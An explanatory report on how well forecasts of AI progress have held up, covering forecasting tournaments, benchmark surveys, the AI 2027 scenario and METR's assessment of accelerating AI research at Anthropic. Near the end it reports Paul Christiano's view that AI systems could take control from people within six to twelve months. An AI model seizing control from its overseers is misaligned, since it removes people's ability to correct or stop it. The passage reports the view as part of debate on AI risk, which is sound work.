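Two AI safety researchers had made a public bet on the same event. In early 2022, Paul Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought progress might come in sudden jumps, gave it at least 16%. Neither claimed that gold was likely. Yudkowsky was closer, but if his figure was 16%, the result favours his view by only two to one.

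Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

In the same tournament, these forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were about 30 and 60 times too high. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

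The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes, so near-term accuracy is little help in judging which long-term forecasts are right.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. It received 421 sets of forecasts, mostly from followers and newsletter readers, and Epoch AI helped analyse them. The table gives two starting scores where OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model raised the record score while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, zero is the score of the code each system starts with, and one is a score set by human experts.

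| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

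These forecasts were far better than those of 2021, although the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled out. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody tested newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which might have scored higher.

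The forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, a hacking test. Some forecasters reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because regulators and the public might take them as a sign of danger.

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's audit a month later suggested a higher share. But at least one model has passed the tests on each of 87% of the problems, so a score above 80.9% was possible.

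Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of those intervals contained the result, very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld share may be based on an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch later corrected. Five results are also only limited evidence of calibration, however many people forecast them, because one unexpected result can make hundreds of intervals wrong at once.

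Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in Grace and colleagues' surveys, so they were not typical of AI researchers. The survey provides no evidence that people who expect HLMI soon are better at predicting benchmarks. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than the others, by a margin small enough to be chance.

### Risks, revenue and public concern

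Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that model autonomy would do the same, and a 30% chance that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. Their forecast for persuasion can't be checked because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

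The Brier score of the three median forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to establish a pattern, and all three depended on how OpenAI judged its own models. In the reasoning behind the 30% forecast, many respondents argued that AI would struggle to help experts invent new kinds of threat, which seems to have been correct. But OpenAI's rule also allowed a high rating if AI gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon this would happen.

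Their revenue forecast was further off. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains a good part of the error, but the forecasters also underestimated revenue growth, which was nearly fivefold.

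They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. They were right that concern would rise but greatly overestimated the increase.

AI Digest's new survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its forecasts cannot be checked yet. For example, Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies one of the survey's questions and will use data up to 31 December. The market's prices imply a median doubling time of three and a half to four months.

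### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, published an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It described how AI might develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed, and listed three errors:

- The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024.
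- AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 rather than 2025.
- The rise in AI-written propaganda that Kokotajlo had expected did not happen.

The first two events came more than a year earlier than he predicted. The writer who praised him was also helping with his next scenario, so the praise needs some discounting. Other people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and an essay that proved inaccurate would have attracted less attention four years later. Kokotajlo's later forecasts are a fairer test because readers were already paying attention to him when he made them.

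The most prominent scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent by about the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, they had raised the figure to about 75% based on more data. At that pace, a year of real progress covers about nine months of the scenario.

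They calculate this by giving each prediction a multiplier, which is 1 if progress matched the scenario, 2 if it was twice as fast and 0.5 if it was half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October, about six months later. In the scenario, the leading company reached that valuation in June, after about two months, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as predicted.

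The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the multipliers. Suppose eight predictions about computing power have a multiplier of 1, and two about valuations have a multiplier of 0.4. The average over all ten predictions is 0.88, but the average of the two categories is 0.7. Averaging by category gave them between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. They think the category figures are a better guide, and those figures are also less favorable to their scenario.

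Results were ahead of the scenario on some measures and behind on others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's intended forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

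Progress slower than the scenario doesn't show that the team was overconfident. Astral Codex Ten described the scenario as roughly the team's 80th percentile for speed, so the team thought slower progress was more likely. Kokotajlo's median for the start of the rapid phase had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication.

The group's staff also entered AI Digest's 2025 survey. The three who shared their names ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Kokotajlo was 41st, but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. He did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than there was.

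### Experts and superforecasters

Since that tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute has set up a panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters that answers new questions several times a year. In April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the institute asked what the record would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

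On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Naam reads the model's 80% horizon as about four hours. If that is right, AI passed all three median forecasts almost eight months before the deadline. METR's figures have wide error bars, so the true horizon might have been shorter than the forecasts, but such an early result still counts against their accuracy.

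The experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answer here, but they disagreed more about what would follow. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the median expert expected it in 2030. The superforecasters had been the more cautious group in the 2022 tournament. One group may soon have the better record on this question, but too few of the panel's AI questions have been resolved to rank the two groups.

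### Forecasts that came too early

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small independent site AI Forecast Ledger, collects eleven of the best-known predictions about AI. By September, the site counted five as settled and only one of those, gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, as correct. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

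In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. Hinton had based his advice on a forecast about reading scans, but radiologists also decide which scans to take, treat patients and advise other doctors. Training a radiologist takes many years, so hospitals would have faced a shortage if medical schools had followed his advice.

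In April 2019, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year, and when it opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. Waymo ran taxis without drivers, but only in a few cities. Long before 2020, cars could drive themselves most of the time, but they could not yet handle rare events safely enough to remove the driver. Forecasters had no way to measure that ability by watching a demonstration.

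The prediction about agents is harder to grade. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and the Ledger counts this as a miss. *AI 2027* had made a similar prediction, that coding agents would work more like employees in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it as fairly accurate, citing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose annualised sales had passed $500 million by September that year. Both verdicts are defensible, because Altman wrote only that it might happen and did not specify how many agents would have to do what kind of work.

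Some sceptics have also conceded that their forecasts were wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of old forecasts, includes one that Jessica Taylor made in 2023 about a puzzle that involves writing a sequence of 20 words in which certain words repeat a set number of times. She thought that by 2025 AI might solve that exact puzzle but would probably fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked her forecast as false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from models that reason before they answer.

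### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) makes the best case that forecasts nearly always underestimate AI progress. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Critics accused him of believing company hype in a March 2025 article, but his own forecasts in that article also underestimated progress.

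According to Todd, the heads of AI companies were usually too optimistic, but only a little. A reader who assumed that events they forecast for six months away would take six to 18 months would have done well. Calling that a small error is generous, since an event that takes 18 months instead of six takes three times as long as forecast. A company that hired or dismissed staff based on such a forecast could lose a year's wages.

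Todd's period also includes AI's exceptional results in mathematics. Other forecasts for part of that period overestimated the pace of progress, including those for SWE-bench Verified and most of the numbers in *AI 2027*. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, for 2025, she had overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated how useful AI would be. Her errors contradict a second common belief, that people do the reverse.

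Lists of famous misses can't show how accurate forecasts have been, because people choose them after they know the results. A writer can find that most milestones came late or not at all by collecting executives' loud promises, or that AI beat expectations by collecting surprises. Questions written before anyone knew the answers are a fairer test. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 such questions about AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reported that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the site had found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased about the speed of progress, but it predates the surprises that Todd and others have in mind.

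The direction of the error also differs between kinds of forecast. Forecasts of benchmark performance made in 2021 were far too low, and later ones have erred in both directions. The few results available on the dangers of AI suggest that forecasters underestimated them. Forecasters also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, but expected it to replace workers too soon. Both errors are possible because a firm can buy AI for all its programmers in a month and still employ every one of them.

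Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that forecasting researchers have two explanations for the run of underestimates. One is that the underestimates all reflect a single mistake. AI capabilities tend to advance together, so people who were too pessimistic about AI between 2022 and 2026 would have missed dozens of milestones for the same reason. If so, there is no reason to expect the next error to be another underestimate.

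The other explanation is that AI is unusual. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for present circumstances, but people who relied on one big idea, such as scaling laws, have done better on AI. If this explanation is right, superforecasters will keep predicting AI milestones too late until they change their method.

The evidence so far favours the first explanation for benchmarks. Once forecasters had seen how quickly scores could jump, their forecasts were no longer consistently too low, and were too high for MATH in 2023 and for FrontierMath after o3, as one would expect if they were correcting a shared mistake. But nobody corrected enough to foresee the mathematical results of September 2026. Adding a fixed allowance for surprise to every AI question would have improved some of these forecasts and made others worse.

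### Can AI systems forecast AI?

AI systems have become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people on ForecastBench, which, according to Epoch AI, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from public databases. In July 2026, the institute announced that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference between them.

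On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest on world events, for the first time. Other AI systems took second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that contest but a 95% chance of winning one before 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

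Other dated forecasts of this milestone have had mixed results. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By May, standard models were close to the ordinary users but had not passed them. The best specialised systems, which add research tools and instructions to a standard model, appear to have matched the professionals well before mid-2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. That forecast is still open because AI appears only to have drawn level so far.

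These results call for caution. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's tests and about 80 outside sources, still placed bots below the best human forecasters. Luck also plays a large part in a contest with about fifty questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares recent tournament wins to exhibition matches, even though its writer works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the leading bots.

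Success on elections and wars doesn't show that these systems can forecast AI progress. A bot could do badly on AI questions and still have an excellent overall score on Metaculus, because AI is only one of the subjects covered. Astral Codex Ten lists forecasting AI progress as an unsolved problem, and reports that both the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. OpenAI announced its proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, within months.

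An AI forecaster might share the superforecasters' weakness because it uses their method. Its main advantage is that it can look up far more past cases than a person can. This helps it forecast an election in a country that has held twenty, but helps less with an event that has never happened, such as AI solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Users can't easily correct for this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster instructed to assume fast progress raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what fast progress would change. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. A government that wants to know what to do if AI automates research by 2030 would be asking a conditional question.

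## When will AI be able to do AI research without people?

AI companies already use AI for much of the work of building better AI, but people still decide what to try and judge the results. The AI Futures Project uses the term *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) for AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In the group's latest forecast, from November 2026, every contributor thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, the contributor who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

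New evidence about Anthropic prompted most of that change. The date can move so far because AI that speeds up AI research also shortens the wait for better AI.

### How the feedback works

Better AI helps researchers make the next improvement sooner, and that improvement helps them make the one after it. The cycle speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the research gets harder.

Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement doubles the amount of research a company can do in a month. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months (12 × 1.5 / 2) and the third takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more each time.

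According to METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper in July 2026 that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could sustain itself. To judge whether it could, forecasters need to know how fast the research is getting harder as well as how large the speed-up is today. The speed-up alone is not enough, because AI doubles the company's research capacity in both versions of the example.

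Even if the cycle sustains itself, a small error in estimating today's speed-up can move the forecast date by years. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. AI's extra contribution would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If it kept doubling at that rate, AI would make progress ten times as fast about a year later. The table keeps the May figure at 1.2 and changes only the November figure.

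| AI's speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time of AI's extra contribution | Wait for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 10 months | 50 months |
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 19 months |
| 1.7 | 3.3 months | 12 months |
| 2.0 | 2.6 months | 8 months |

The November figure sets both the starting level and the rate of growth. Tenfold is a round number, and real growth may not be this regular, but the table shows why a slight disagreement about the present can lead to forecasts that are years apart.

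### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published five main forecasts since April 2025. The earlier ones are about either the whole scenario or the Automated Coder, an AI that would replace software engineers rather than researchers, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Published | Forecast | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | In *AI 2027*, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by about the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's own median for the start of the rapid phase was 2028. | A projection in which AI's time horizon passes a year of work by the end of 2027 |
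| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes three to five years later than in the group's older model. | Mostly corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | The Automated Coder comes sooner. | Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median is about 2030. | Estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers, together with time horizons and revenue |
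| November 2026 | All the authors expect a SAR in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December change came mostly from mistakes the group found in its own work, so the changing dates don't mean that AI progress slowed sharply in late 2025 and then recovered.

Other people have reached much later dates with similar methods. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the group's model to eight parameters and estimated that AI research and development would be 99% automated in about 2032, according to METR.

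### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR's list of what it could see, quoted by thezvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 people.

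Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not pay for METR's work but provided free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They based this judgement on everything they saw, including non-public evidence.

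The benchmark evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that released and unreleased models could be placed on the same timeline.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
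| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa also reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone can't rule out a small acceleration.

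The estimated speed-up also depends on when the trend is assumed to have changed. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyses Anthropic's models up to April 2026, finds that growth became 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The second figure is higher because the faster period then consists of little more than one large jump.

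METR's newer data make it less likely that the earlier jump was a one-off. Infobae reports that the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because METR added newer, unreleased models. If the earlier jump had been a one-off, adding later models should have lowered the estimate.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the gap between it and the 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later change in progress look bigger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison across companies misleading. These explanations have opposite implications for the 1.9, and METR did not choose between them.

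### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

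The staff's own estimates were much higher than METR's. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. People had answered quickly, and someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait weeks for a training run.

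METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk", partly because the sample was small. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

Records of code give a less subjective estimate, but people disagree about how to interpret them. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that under standard economic assumptions, this increase means that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he is right,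 doubling each researcher's output would make progress less than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power.

One of METR's interviewees said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. EconoTimes reports that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact task in model training independently, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon matter more. There is therefore much stronger evidence that AI speeds up researchers than that it could replace them.

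### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. It could publish its conclusions and disclose where they depended on hidden evidence, but it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

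His reason is plausible, but Anthropic's earlier public account had also been more reassuring than its private one. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

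The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either figure, but it matters because Anthropic attaches safety commitments to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

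McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against that policy. Forecasters would benefit most if the analysis also included the month-by-month trend in AI's contribution, because the date depends strongly on the growth rate.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's assessment. They converted METR's figures into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone by adding roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 (0.72) to the original pace of 1. They estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

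They stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If progress grew with the square root of research labour, for example, a company would need 2.9 times as much labour to go 1.7 times as fast, and AI would have to supply the additional labour.

The group then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive. Some extend a trend in *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The group treats this skill as the main thing AI still lacks.

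| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the group's model in which AI's speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
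| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also points to 2027, but only by assuming that better software can sustain the feedback without faster growth in computing power. The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027, because the recent pace is already so fast.

The methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it, and the last uses the kind of staff reports that METR considers very weak. The methods also assume that research taste, or automation, will keep improving at its recent rate up to the level of the best researchers. In early 2026, Redwood Research thought that judgement was improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If that is still true, a forecaster who extends the general trend will get a date that is too early.

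The February 2027 median is also questionable because it comes only from runs that match the speed-up, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. Those runs are therefore the model's most extreme, and they combine several unusual assumptions. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the remaining runs gave later dates.

A surprise that large should also make a forecaster consider whether the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if AI's true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 15% of the time if it were lower. A forecaster who had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance should then raise that to about 14% (0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, out of a total of 0.168). To conclude that the speed-up is probably real, the forecaster must trust METR more than that or distrust the old model. The AI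 Futures Project chose to distrust its model, which is reasonable because the model had needed large corrections before. But the group looked for the cause of the error and came to no strong conclusion, so its new dates still rest partly on a model it has not yet fixed.

### Naam's evidence from real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks these forecasts rely on the wrong kind of evidence. He argues that benchmarks measure neat tasks, while AI research consists of messy ones, and that figures from inside AI companies now show how large the difference is.

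OpenAI published the first such figures in September 2026. They showed how often its AI succeeded on internal tasks of different lengths in each month from January to July. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini Argon. OpenAI then released a more detailed update in November, which used a revised method and covered more months.

Naam uses these figures to estimate that the 80% horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. His number for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for errors in the tools AI uses as well as for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much.

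He compares them with benchmark estimates of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. These estimates are derived from scores on the capabilities index, since a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

Part of the gap was expected, because METR's task lengths are the times that generally skilled programmers need, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would cut nine hours to just under an hour, which is still more than three times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam attributes the rest to how people build benchmarks. Benchmark builders need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out work with unclear goals and work whose success is a matter of opinion.

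Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew slowly between June and October. That slow growth matters even more for a SAR than the size of the gap, because a SAR would have to take over these real-work tasks.

### How strong is his objection?

Naam's data come from actual research, which makes them more relevant to a SAR than any benchmark. They also fit OpenAI's report that people often had to step in on tasks lasting a few hours. But his case has three weaknesses.

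Researchers may have given the models harder tasks between June and October, as they tend to do when an assistant improves. The success rate would then rise slowly even if AI improved quickly. OpenAI could test this by giving new models the same internal tasks it gave old ones. It has also revised its method, which makes comparisons with its earlier figures less certain.

Handing short tasks to an AI can also speed up research a lot. A researcher who gives it twenty ten-minute jobs a day, checks the results and reruns the ones that fail may complete many more experiments, even though the AI can't run a project alone. Naam's 16 minutes and METR's doubling could therefore both be correct. Naam's evidence is stronger against an early SAR, which would have to manage whole projects, than against METR's estimate of the present pace.

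Finally, he uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so the two sides are largely describing different companies. He blames Anthropic for this, since OpenAI published its figures and Anthropic had METR's best evidence removed. He calls that irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and his complaint is fair.

METR had already listed the index's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate might be too high (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). It also gave reasons the estimate might be too low, including evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's practical effects. METR was unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-defined tasks, which include most of the decisions a research leader makes.

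### Is money the cause?

Naam also questions what caused the acceleration. He cites the economists Imas and Garicano, who attribute much of it to spending and other inputs, though he notes that their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. He also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the leading companies, which is easier than moving ahead of them.

These explanations conflict with METR's less than they seem to. METR was confident only that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause, so the cause could still be higher spending on researchers, experiments or running AI agents. Spending on agents fits both explanations, because agents can't speed up research unless somebody pays to run them.

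The date depends heavily on the size of AI's contribution. If AI caused 80% of the smaller acceleration that METR found across all developers, its speed-up would be about 1.3. A tenfold speed-up would then be four years away instead of one, under the assumptions in the first table.

Revenue growth can mislead in the same way. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total grew faster, which didn't require either company to speed up.

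### Christiano and Mowshowitz

In 2022, Paul Christiano expected fairly smooth AI progress, but he now expects very rapid progress very soon. He thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months, and wants companies to pause until they are much better at security and at making AI do what people intend.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down. He advises people to make plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

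He also thinks METR's assessment should not have surprised anyone who had listened to the companies. A document for Claude Opus 5.5 from about six weeks earlier contained an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The criticism has some merit, but outsiders had good reason to wait for METR, because the companies benefit from seeming close to powerful AI and METR had found Anthropic's evidence inadequate as recently as May.

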